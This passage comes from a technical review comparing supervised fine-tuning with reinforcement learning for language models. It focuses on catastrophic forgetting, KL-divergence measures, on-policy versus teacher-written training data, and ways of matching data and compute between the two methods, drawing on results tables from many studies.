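| Are the prompts equally hard for this model? | Base model's pass rate per prompt | Several rollouts per prompt and a checker |
| How unfamiliar are the SFT responses? | Surprisal, beside that of the model's own rollouts | One forward pass per response |
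| How much of the author's behavior does the base model lack? | KL, author first | Samples and probabilities from the author |
| How far did training move the model on a given task? | JS on fixed prefixes from that task | Both models' next-token distributions |
| Can old rollouts stand in for new ones? | Effective sample size and mean weight | Log-probabilities under both policies |
| Does SFT start from partial responses that the model would reach itself? | MMD between sets of prefixes | Rollouts and an embedding |

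A small difference by any of these measures doesn't mean the data are good. A model's own wrong answers are very close to the model by all of them, but SFT on those answers would reinforce its mistakes.

The training data with the lowest surprisal aren't always the best, even when they come from strong teachers and look correct. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the solutions from Magistral-Small had the lowest surprisal of the six sets they list, at 0.55, and led to a score of 47.6%. Solutions from Qwen-3-8B had a slightly higher surprisal, 0.65, but led to a score of 52.0%. Those from GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher surprisal, 1.36, and led to the worst score of the three,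 42.7%. Across the five students, average surprisal had an absolute rank correlation of 0.49 with the final results, slightly lower than the 0.53 for response length.

Yang and colleagues predict results much better by also counting how many tokens the model assigns a higher probability than the one in the data. They divide the sum of these ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals. A low ratio means that the text is surprising but still among the model's leading options. The ratio correlates with results at 0.86, and 200 responses per teacher are enough to estimate it. However, lowering the cap to 50 cuts the correlation to 0.70, and the evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics. The ratio helps with choosing SFT data but doesn't measure the distance between two datasets, which could have the same ratio and still be far apart.

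## Choosing who writes the supervised responses

Researchers can get SFT responses from people or a stronger model. They can also sample them from the base model before training starts, from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), or from a copy of the model already trained with RL. Even when a checker has removed the wrong answers from all of these datasets, they can have quite different effects.

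A stronger model can solve problems that the base model never solves, so its responses may teach more of the target task. But the base model tends to assign those responses lower probability, which several experiments have linked to forgetting.

### What a correct answer costs

Suppose that for some prompt the base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct answers and fitting them exactly would produce a model that gives A five times in six and B once in six. Its distance from the base model is

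$$\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \tfrac{5}{6}\ln\frac{5/6}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1/6}{0.1} = \ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.51$$

A teacher who always writes B is also always right, but copying that teacher exactly costs $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30.

No model that is always right can cost less than 0.51. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, give a short proof. Let $p$ be the base model, $Z$ the total probability it gives to correct answers, and $p_C$ the base model restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to one. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

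$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C) + \ln\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the other term is zero only when $q = p_C$. In the example, copying the teacher adds $\ln 6$, or 1.79, to the unavoidable 0.51.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove the same result and argue that RL tends toward this solution because it reweights responses the model already gives. Their theorem requires idealized conditions, including that each update fits the reweighted responses almost exactly. A single gradient step doesn't fit them that closely. It raises the probability of A faster than that of B because the model samples A more often, so after RL the model may give A nearly every time. Even then, its KL divergence from the original model would be only $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

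The opposite order, KL(base || new), is infinite for any model that is always right here, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers and the new one never does. Real models keep a little probability on everything. Suppose both trained models still give wrong answers 1% of the time, and the one that copied the teacher also gives A 1% of the time:

| Source of the SFT responses | KL, new first | KL, base first |
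|---|---|---|
| Base model's own correct answers | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Teacher who always writes B | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The teacher's data gave a higher total in either order. With the base model first, though, 1.48 of the total in each row comes from moving away from wrong answers, which is the purpose of the training.

### Forgetting across many runs

To test whether this matters in practice, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA-7B, to pick up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the team kept one correct response per prompt. RL on the language tasks used GRPO with 64 responses per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty.

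Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on older ones. Comparing one SFT run with one RL run would have been misleading, because a higher learning rate often improves the new task while worsening forgetting. For the language models, the older tasks were six benchmarks that included general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. The researchers then compared the Pareto frontiers of SFT and RL. A run is on the frontier if no other run of the same method does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

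RL's frontier was nearly flat, so the models learned the new tasks with little loss elsewhere. SFT's frontier sloped downward, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Repeating SFT on the chemistry task with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same tradeoff.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They needed hundreds of runs, so they built a toy task in which a small network labels images of handwritten digits and any label with the right parity counts as correct. For example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct labels for a picture of a 6. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on images of clothing, which the network had learned to label earlier.

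KL(base || new), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation between runs. SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. KL(new || base) had an $R^2$ of 0.93, and measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved had values between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, KL(base || new) reached 0.71. The theorem about RL uses KL(new || base), so it doesn't fully explain why KL(base || new) predicts forgetting, although the two did almost equally well in the toy task.

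The toy task also let researchers calculate ideal SFT labels, called "oracle" labels, which follow the base model's probabilities over the correct labels, rescaled to sum to one. (Shenfeld and colleagues define them with the base-first order, but among correct answers both orders give the same distribution.) SFT on the oracle labels kept more of the old task than RL did at the same accuracy on the new one. This is probably the best evidence that the data can produce the whole gap, since the training method was plain SFT. But the network had only ten possible outputs, and nobody can calculate such labels for long text.

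In the same toy task, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL on both old and new images. The same comparison can help diagnose a gap between SFT and RL in other tasks. If SFT on the RL model's responses does as well as RL, the final result doesn't depend on the RL update itself. But those responses contain whatever RL discovered, so this doesn't show that SFT could have found it without RL.

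Finally, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions, to separate the source of the responses from the use of wrong answers:

| Objective | Who writes the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Stronger model | No | High |
| SimPO | External models | Yes | High |

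1–0 REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. SimPO raises the probability of a correct response relative to a wrong one. The results depended on the source of the responses, and adding wrong answers to external data didn't help.

### Saved responses and fresh ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Retaining by Doing* that rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) with all the responses sampled once from the base model often fails, even though the results above might suggest using it.

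The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task per run: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After each run, they measured the average drop in score on the two other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. They included the safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety behavior, but the average doesn't show how much of the drop came from those tests.

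For the two larger models, SFT used responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each entry gives the gain on the target task and then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement:

| Model and target task | SFT, stronger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
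| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Training on the stronger model's answers improved instruction following the most, but in five of the six cases performance on other tasks dropped by more than instruction following gained. In one extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown. After RL on Countdown, it was 42.0%.

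A score of zero may partly reflect a change in answer format rather than lost ability. To check for this in their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means identical to the base model, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, so SFT had changed more than the format, at least in their case.

For the two smaller models, Chen and colleagues report the drop for SFT on the initial model's own correct answers too. KL(base || new) on the target task follows in brackets:

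| Model and target task | SFT, own saved answers | SFT, stronger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
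| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Training on the model's own saved answers gave worse results than training on the stronger model's in three of the six cases. Correct answers sampled from the base model follow the KL-minimal distribution $p_C$ exactly, but the proof is about the whole distribution, and SFT trains on only a few samples from it. Chen and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs. SFT keeps raising the probability of those responses even after they have become likely, so the model can move far past $p_C$. The large KL values in the table fit this explanation. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short of the target score, even with more epochs.

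Chen and colleagues then sampled new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch, and again kept only the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the target accuracy of SFT on the stronger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. So SFT can get most of RL's protection without new samples at every step. They also ran SFT on the responses that GRPO had generated during training, which gave slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. (A dataset can also mix an RL model's responses with a teacher's.)

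Resampling once per epoch may not be enough for every task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to write shorter solutions. With continual resampling, the solutions became much shorter and accuracy held up. A variant that trained on a fixed dataset for one epoch, and repeated this seven times, shortened the solutions only modestly and lost a lot of accuracy. That schedule seems close to resampling each epoch, although the result concerns performance on the target task, not forgetting.

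The table also shows that KL is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL of 3.0, but only 6.2 points after SFT on a stronger model's IFEval answers, with a KL of 47.8. GRPO consistently had low KL and low forgetting, so KL separates the methods much better than it ranks the SFT datasets by forgetting.

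### The Gaussian mixture argument

RL minimizes a KL divergence whose first argument is the model's distribution. Many researchers expect this to make a model abandon old behavior quickly, because it favors concentrating on one good region. Chen and colleagues use a simulation in which a "response" is a number to explain why RL might instead preserve old behavior. The ideal policy is a mixture of two bell curves. One, centered at −3, represents existing abilities and holds 75% of the probability, and the other, centered at 3.5, represents the target task. SFT learns from samples of the target-task curve, while RL learns from the model's own samples.

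If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old region to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new curve had grown by 0.9 (out of a possible 1), the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under SFT and 0.70 under RL. SFT therefore caused slightly less forgetting, which matches the usual view.

If the model itself has two curves, one already near −3 and a smaller one at 0.5, RL moves the smaller curve to 3.5 and leaves the other nearly untouched. SFT takes probability from the old curve to cover the new data, and loses 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues think the two-curve case is closer to a real language model, which already has many kinds of behavior. RL also began to cause forgetting when they placed the smaller curve farther from its target.

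Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the simulation into theorems. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability that the model gives to its old curve. If the curves don't overlap and the model already fits both perfectly, the SFT loss on new data reduces to

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

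With $\beta = 0.75$ the loss is 1.39, and it reaches zero only at $\beta = 0$. So SFT on new data alone removes the old behavior completely, even though the model could represent both. The RL objective instead has its minimum at the correct share.

The comparison is uneven because the RL objective in these theorems targets the full mixture, while the SFT data leave out the old behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old curve, the best value of $\beta$ becomes $\lambda$, so the theorem is partly about missing data. It also doesn't explain why RL without a KL penalty forgets so little in the experiments, since that objective doesn't refer to old behavior.

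*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a practical way to reduce forgetting without changing the SFT loss. The latest checkpoint answers a small number of prompts from earlier tasks, and the answers that pass a reward filter are added to the SFT data. The method requires prompts from the earlier tasks and a way to score the answers.

### The dispute over failed attempts

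Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, agree that RL forgets less but explain it differently. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven datasets, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on ScienceQA's science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of training. On MMMU, a general test that was not one of the seven datasets, the score fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with SFT but rose from 52.1% to 54.2% with RL. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL, which may account for some of the difference.

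Shenfeld and colleagues summarize this explanation as learning from wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues describe it as an effect of the advantage estimate, but both dispute it. Models trained with 1–0 REINFORCE forgot little, which suggests that RL doesn't need wrong answers to preserve old abilities. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE runs on MMLU and Countdown, which had no advantage estimate, are also evidence against the explanation. They are weaker evidence because several of them learned much less than GRPO, and a model that learns less is likely to forget less. On Countdown, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

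However, in the June 2026 text of their paper, Lai and colleagues instead credit the way RL concentrates its updates on prompts for which the model can already produce meaningful responses, while prompts beyond its ability have little effect. The 1–0 REINFORCE result doesn't count against this explanation, because that method also learns nothing from a prompt that the model never solves. SFT on the initial model's own correct answers is a better test. It also drops such prompts but still caused a lot of forgetting, so selecting manageable prompts can't be enough on its own, though it could contribute.

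RL's advantage also has limits. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports an experiment with jigsaw puzzles, chosen because they were absent from pre-training data. Models trained with SFT learned the puzzles quickly but forgot a great deal, while models trained with RL kept their prior knowledge but learned more slowly. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evidence for RL's resistance to forgetting comes from outdated or very similar benchmarks. It reports that models trained with standard RL forget severely on a newer and more varied set of multimodal reasoning tasks.

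### Making a teacher's responses fit the model

When the base model can't solve a problem, none of its own samples contain a correct answer to train on. The response has to come from another source, but it may be possible to keep its useful content while reducing its mismatch with what the base model would write.

Two studies suggest that part of the mismatch is unnecessary. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary SFT data with a model's own rollouts, token by token. Only the SFT data contained a large group of tokens to which the model gave low probability while being confident about a different token. Ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy reduced forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier mathematically and finds that correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting if training also fits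 their style.

The simplest remedy is to collect several correct responses to each instruction and choose the one most familiar to the base model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) introduced a method for this, called GRAPE, in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. It keeps the response to which the base model assigns the highest probability. They tested it on about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic instructions, with responses from models of several families. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7% on coding and mathematics benchmarks after training on the responses GRAPE selected, compared with 42.9% after training on responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 41.5% and 38.8%.

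Zhang and colleagues also found that training responses can be too familiar to the model. They fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4% when trained this way, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions. The benchmarks mostly measure the skills being trained, so these results provide little evidence about forgetting.

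Choosing among existing responses works only if one of them fits the model. Rewriting can produce a better fit. Earlier methods asked the model to rewrite a reference solution in its own words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that a model writes differently when it is rewriting a given solution. The result may be natural for that prompt but unlikely when the model sees only the question.

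They therefore used RL to train a separate rewriter, a small set of adapter weights on top of the frozen base model. A rewrite earns a reward only if its answer is correct and another model judges its reasoning valid. It then earns more if the base model finds it probable given the question alone, and if it differs from other rewrites of the same solution. Ordinary SFT follows, with the original solution wherever the rewrite fails the checks. The scores below are averages over mathematics benchmarks and over general ones:

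| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, math | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, math | Mistral-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.90 | 45.21 | 10.61 | 40.53 |
| SFT on original solutions | 21.81 | 37.26 | 15.37 | 32.76 |
| SFT on prompted rewrites | 19.84 | 40.32 | 13.77 | 35.36 |
| SFT on the trained rewriter's solutions | 21.12 | 43.17 | 16.47 | 37.55 |
| GRPO | 19.83 | 43.18 | 13.55 | 36.28 |

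For Llama-3.2-3B, the trained rewriter kept about three quarters of SFT's gain in mathematics and avoided about three quarters of SFT's loss in general ability. Removing the reward for probable text lowered the general score from 43.17 to 39.37, which supports the idea that familiar text protects other abilities. The GRPO model may have been disadvantaged in mathematics because it was limited to the same number of trainable adapter weights as the rewriter.

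Training the rewriter took about 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the SFT run that followed, but one rewriter can be used for several subjects. The rewriter trained on mathematics also worked on medical questions. SFT on its rewrites gave a slightly lower medical score than SFT on the originals (63.85% vs. 64.78%) but a higher general score (43.22 vs. 35.60).

Karan and colleagues target the KL-minimal distribution $p_C$ itself, without using a rewriter. Their method starts from the expert's response and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It rejects any version that isn't equivalent to the original. In mathematics, a version is equivalent if it uses the expert's information and reaches the right answer. The method accepts or rejects the remaining versions according to their probability under the base model, with a correction for how likely each was to be proposed. This is the Metropolis–Hastings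 algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In the earlier example, it would start at B and, after enough steps, would be at A with probability 5/6.

Each step either reduces KL(new || base), the divergence of the response distribution from the base model, or leaves it unchanged. Reaching $p_C$ can take an impractical number of steps, so the method builds responses block by block, which only approximates $p_C$. On chemistry problems, SFT on the resulting data taught the model more and caused less forgetting than either SFT on the original responses or a form of on-policy distillation.

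### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. If only the source of the text mattered, this should preserve the student's old abilities as well as RL does.

Xu and colleagues tested that prediction in *OPDArena* with five Qwen models, one set of mathematics problems and several kinds of teacher. Two of the teachers were copies of the student that had already been through SFT or RL. Another was a larger base model, and the last was the student's own base model with a reference solution in its prompt. The table gives changes in percentage points from the student's starting scores on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks:

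| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, math | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| RL | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from RL-trained copy | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from SFT-trained copy | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| Distillation from larger base model (Qwen3-14B) | −0.76 | −1.29 | +0.24 | −1.05 |
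| Distillation from base model with solution | −0.62 | −0.47 | −3.01 | −0.05 |

The student model generated the training text in all four kinds of distillation, but the results differed widely. Distillation from an RL-trained teacher gave nearly the same results as RL, while distillation from an SFT-trained teacher made Qwen3-8B forget more than SFT itself did. Training on the model's own text therefore doesn't prevent forgetting if the feedback pushes the model toward unfamiliar behavior.

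A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student either. Qwen3-8B's base model scores about the same as the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics and higher on the seven other benchmarks. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.25% in mathematics and 49.59% on the other benchmarks when its teacher was the RL-trained copy, compared with 24.17% and 47.13% when its teacher was Qwen3-8B's base model.

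The same experiment fits poorly with the claim that change on the new task predicts forgetting. Distillation from Qwen3-8B changed Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on mathematics by only 0.006 nats of Jensen–Shannon divergence, about a seventh of the change under RL. Yet the distilled model lost 2.70 points on the other benchmarks, while the RL model lost nothing. On those benchmarks, distillation had changed the predictions about three times as much as RL. Across all five models, Xu and colleagues found that change outside the training task tracked forgetting more consistently than change on it. In Nie's small experiment, nearly equal drift came with very different amounts of forgetting, which also suggests that a single measure of distance isn't enough to predict forgetting.

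SFT-trained teachers caused trouble partly because they had learned from their reference solutions to open with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", which the student almost never wrote. Xu and colleagues removed only the feedback on the first token of each response. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 3.36 points across the five students, and no student's scores on the other benchmarks moved by more than 0.53 points.

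## Matching the amount of data

Even when SFT and RL use the same prompts, one model can learn from far more text than the other. Researchers can correct for this by giving both methods the same amount of data, but there are at least six reasonable ways to count it, and they lead to very different SFT sets.

### Six ways to count

Suppose an RL run uses three prompts and samples eight rollouts for each. The model gets six right on the first prompt, two on the second and none on the third. Each rollout is 1,000 tokens long. The responses available for SFT are 2,000 tokens long, because a wordier model wrote them. The size of the SFT set then depends on what the researcher decides to match:

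| What SFT matches | SFT examples needed |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 3 |
| Solvable prompts (RL found at least one correct rollout) | 2 |
| Correct rollouts | 8 |
| All rollouts | 24 |
| Tokens | 12 |
| Training computation | 16 |

The last row uses a standard estimate of compute. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token and a backward pass about $4N$, so SFT takes about $6N$. RL also has to generate each token, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates $8N$ per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates $10N$ for runs with a KL penalty, because the reference model must also process the rollouts. In the example, without a KL penalty, RL on 24,000 tokens takes as much compute as SFT on 32,000 tokens, or 16 of the longer responses.

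No SFT set can match all six quantities. If it contains only correct responses, as SFT sets normally do, it can't match both the number of correct rollouts and the total number of rollouts, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Adding wrong responses would make both counts match, but SFT would make those responses more probable, whereas RL makes them less probable. Tokens and training computation can't both match either, because RL generates responses during training and SFT doesn't.

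A researcher could also count the compute used to write the SFT data. That seems fair, but the total then depends on the size of the model that wrote the data and how many of its attempts the checker rejected.

Rollout counts are a poor guide to compute use even when both methods generate their own responses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies (ES), which tries random changes to the weights and needs no backward pass. ES used 90,000 rollouts and GRPO used 19,200, but GRPO took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations because it needed five times as much compute per token and its rollouts were longer.

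The number of prompts is the easiest thing to match, but runs with the same number of prompts can still train on very different amounts of data. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to predict the functions of proteins, using 20,000 examples in every run. On the OOD test, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.32 after SFT alone, 0.80 after RL alone, and 0.97 when 4,000 of the examples were used for SFT and the other 16,000 for RL. However, equal numbers of examples don't mean equal numbers of responses, because each SFT example has one response, while in RL the model normally answers each prompt several times. SFT alone also scored only 0.28 on the familiar version of the task, so the model had barely learned it, and its OOD score is weak evidence about generalization.

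Chu and colleagues matched computation instead. Both choices are defensible, but "the same amount of data" means something different in each study.

### The sets that Hou and colleagues compared

Hou and colleagues built separate SFT sets to match four of these counts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset, using 8 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same problems for one epoch. One version of each SFT set had responses from Qwen3-14B, and another had responses from the RL-trained model.

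| What SFT matches | Contents of the SFT set | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One correct response per prompt, from up to 128 attempts | 15,607 from Qwen3-14B, 14,512 from the RL-trained model |
| Solvable prompts | One correct response for each prompt that RL solved at least once | 9,963 and 10,020 |
| Correct rollouts | As many correct responses to each prompt as RL found | 39,623 |
| All rollouts | The same, plus 98,641 wrong responses | 138,264 |

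The sets in the first row fall short of 17,391 because neither author solved every problem within 128 attempts. The last total is close to $17{,}391 \times 8 = 139{,}128$, so RL seems to have gone through the prompts about once. Only 29% of the rollouts were correct.

All the trained models improved at mathematics by about the same amount. On five mathematics benchmarks, the base model averaged 42.7 and the RL-trained model averaged 50.9. SFT on one response per prompt gave an average of 50.3 when the responses came from Qwen3-14B and 51.3 when they came from the RL-trained model.

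The differences appeared on the OOD test, an average over twelve benchmarks of general reasoning that included science, planning and commonsense questions. The base model scored 33.8 and the RL-trained model 43.8. The SFT scores were:

| Author of the SFT responses | One response per prompt | All rollouts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

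The best mixture took 70% of its responses from the RL-trained model in the smaller set and 90% in the larger one. Matching the number of correct rollouts raised the performance of SFT on the RL-trained model's responses to slightly below that of RL, and adding the wrong rollouts closed the remaining gap. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize as well as RL, or better, when it has the right data and as many rollouts.

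### How much of the gap the amount explains

With one response per prompt from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 8.9 points below RL. Using all the rollouts, almost nine times as many examples, narrowed the gap by only 1.8 points. With the RL-trained model's responses, the same increase narrowed the gap from 5.1 points to 0.1. Extra data helped far more when it came from the RL-trained model, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn more safely from text close to their own. For the same amount of data, switching from Qwen3-14B's responses to the RL-trained model's raised the SFT score by 3.8 points with one response per prompt and by 7.0 points with all the rollouts.

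The SFT runs that matched RL used data wholly or mostly from a model already trained with RL. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, SFT reproduced RL's result, but that doesn't show it could have done so without RL. SFT on the same number of the base model's own responses would test this more directly, but Hou and colleagues tried only data from the two sources and mixtures of them.

The evidence that SFT can do better than RL is weak. The best mixture led by 0.6 points, and each of the two scores has a standard error of a little over 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference. That mixture was also the best of three, and the other two scored 42.9 and 41.3. Choosing the best mixture on the same benchmarks used to report its score tends to inflate that score.

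The standard errors cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the data, because of the computing cost. Nobody knows how much the averages would change in a second run. (There is also some doubt about two of the twelve benchmarks, which a later section examines.)

A replication on Qwen3-8B-Base, with all rollouts matched, gave similar results. RL scored 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's responses 42.1, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses 39.7. An even mixture scored highest, at 42.6. The 90–10 mixture that did best on the first model scored 41.3, less than the RL-trained model's responses alone, so the best ratio doesn't seem to carry over between models. The replication had no smaller SFT sets, so it doesn't show how much the extra data contributed.

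### Training on wrong answers

About 71% of the examples in the largest SFT sets are wrong, but the OOD average rose when Hou and colleagues added these wrong examples.

The researchers suggest that most of the reasoning in a wrong response is still sound. To check this, they sampled 10,000 wrong responses from each dataset and had two language models grade the intermediate steps. Qwen3-32B rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did so in 82%. The researchers checked 200 of each model's grades by hand and disagreed with 3 of Qwen3-32B's and 15 of Qwen2.5's. They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones, and the OOD average hardly changed (43.4 compared with 43.7). This is a fairly mild test, because it replaced only a tenth of the wrong responses.

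Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found something similar with long written-out reasoning. They divided solutions by Qwen3-8B into those with correct and incorrect final answers, then trained Olmo3-7B on equal amounts of each. After 16 epochs, the model trained on incorrect solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. On the AIME mathematics competition, it scored higher on the 2024 problems (40.0% against 37.3%) and slightly lower on the 2025 problems (33.3% against 34.2%). One possible reason is that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. Both studies used long solutions, where a single late error can make the final answer wrong even if most of the reasoning is sound, so the finding may not apply to short answers.

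Wrong answers are another reason that matching the number of rollouts doesn't give the two methods an equal chance to learn. RL solved about 10,000 of its prompts at least once. On the other 7,300 or so, all eight rollouts failed, so every advantage was zero. Because the RL run also had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, these roughly 58,000 rollouts had no effect on the model. RL learned from at most about 80,000 rollouts, whereas the matched SFT run learned from all 138,264.

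This makes another of the study's results harder to interpret. The solvable-prompt sets gave better OOD scores than the prompt-matched sets, even though they were about a third smaller. Hou and colleagues suggest that learning from prompts RL couldn't solve may hurt generalization. But the largest sets put all those prompts back, with eight wrong responses to each, and did best. Perhaps the harm comes from correct solutions far beyond the model's ability rather than from the prompts themselves, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

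### More responses or more training

A larger SFT set normally means more training as well as more varied text. Hou and colleagues tried to separate the two by training longer on smaller sets. In one run, they trained for three epochs on the 39,623 correct responses, a total of 118,869 examples, close to the full set's 138,264. In others, they kept four, two or one of the eight responses to each prompt and trained for two, four or eight epochs respectively. The OOD average was lower in all these runs than with the full set, and Hou and colleagues conclude that the number of different responses matters more than the amount of computation.

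The last of these runs is useful for checking whether the prompt-matched SFT runs scored low because they trained for only one epoch. It had one response per prompt and eight epochs, and the extra epochs on the same responses didn't bring the model up to the level of the full set.

Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite when they held the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of examples. The scores below are averages over GPQA and the two years of AIME:

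| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
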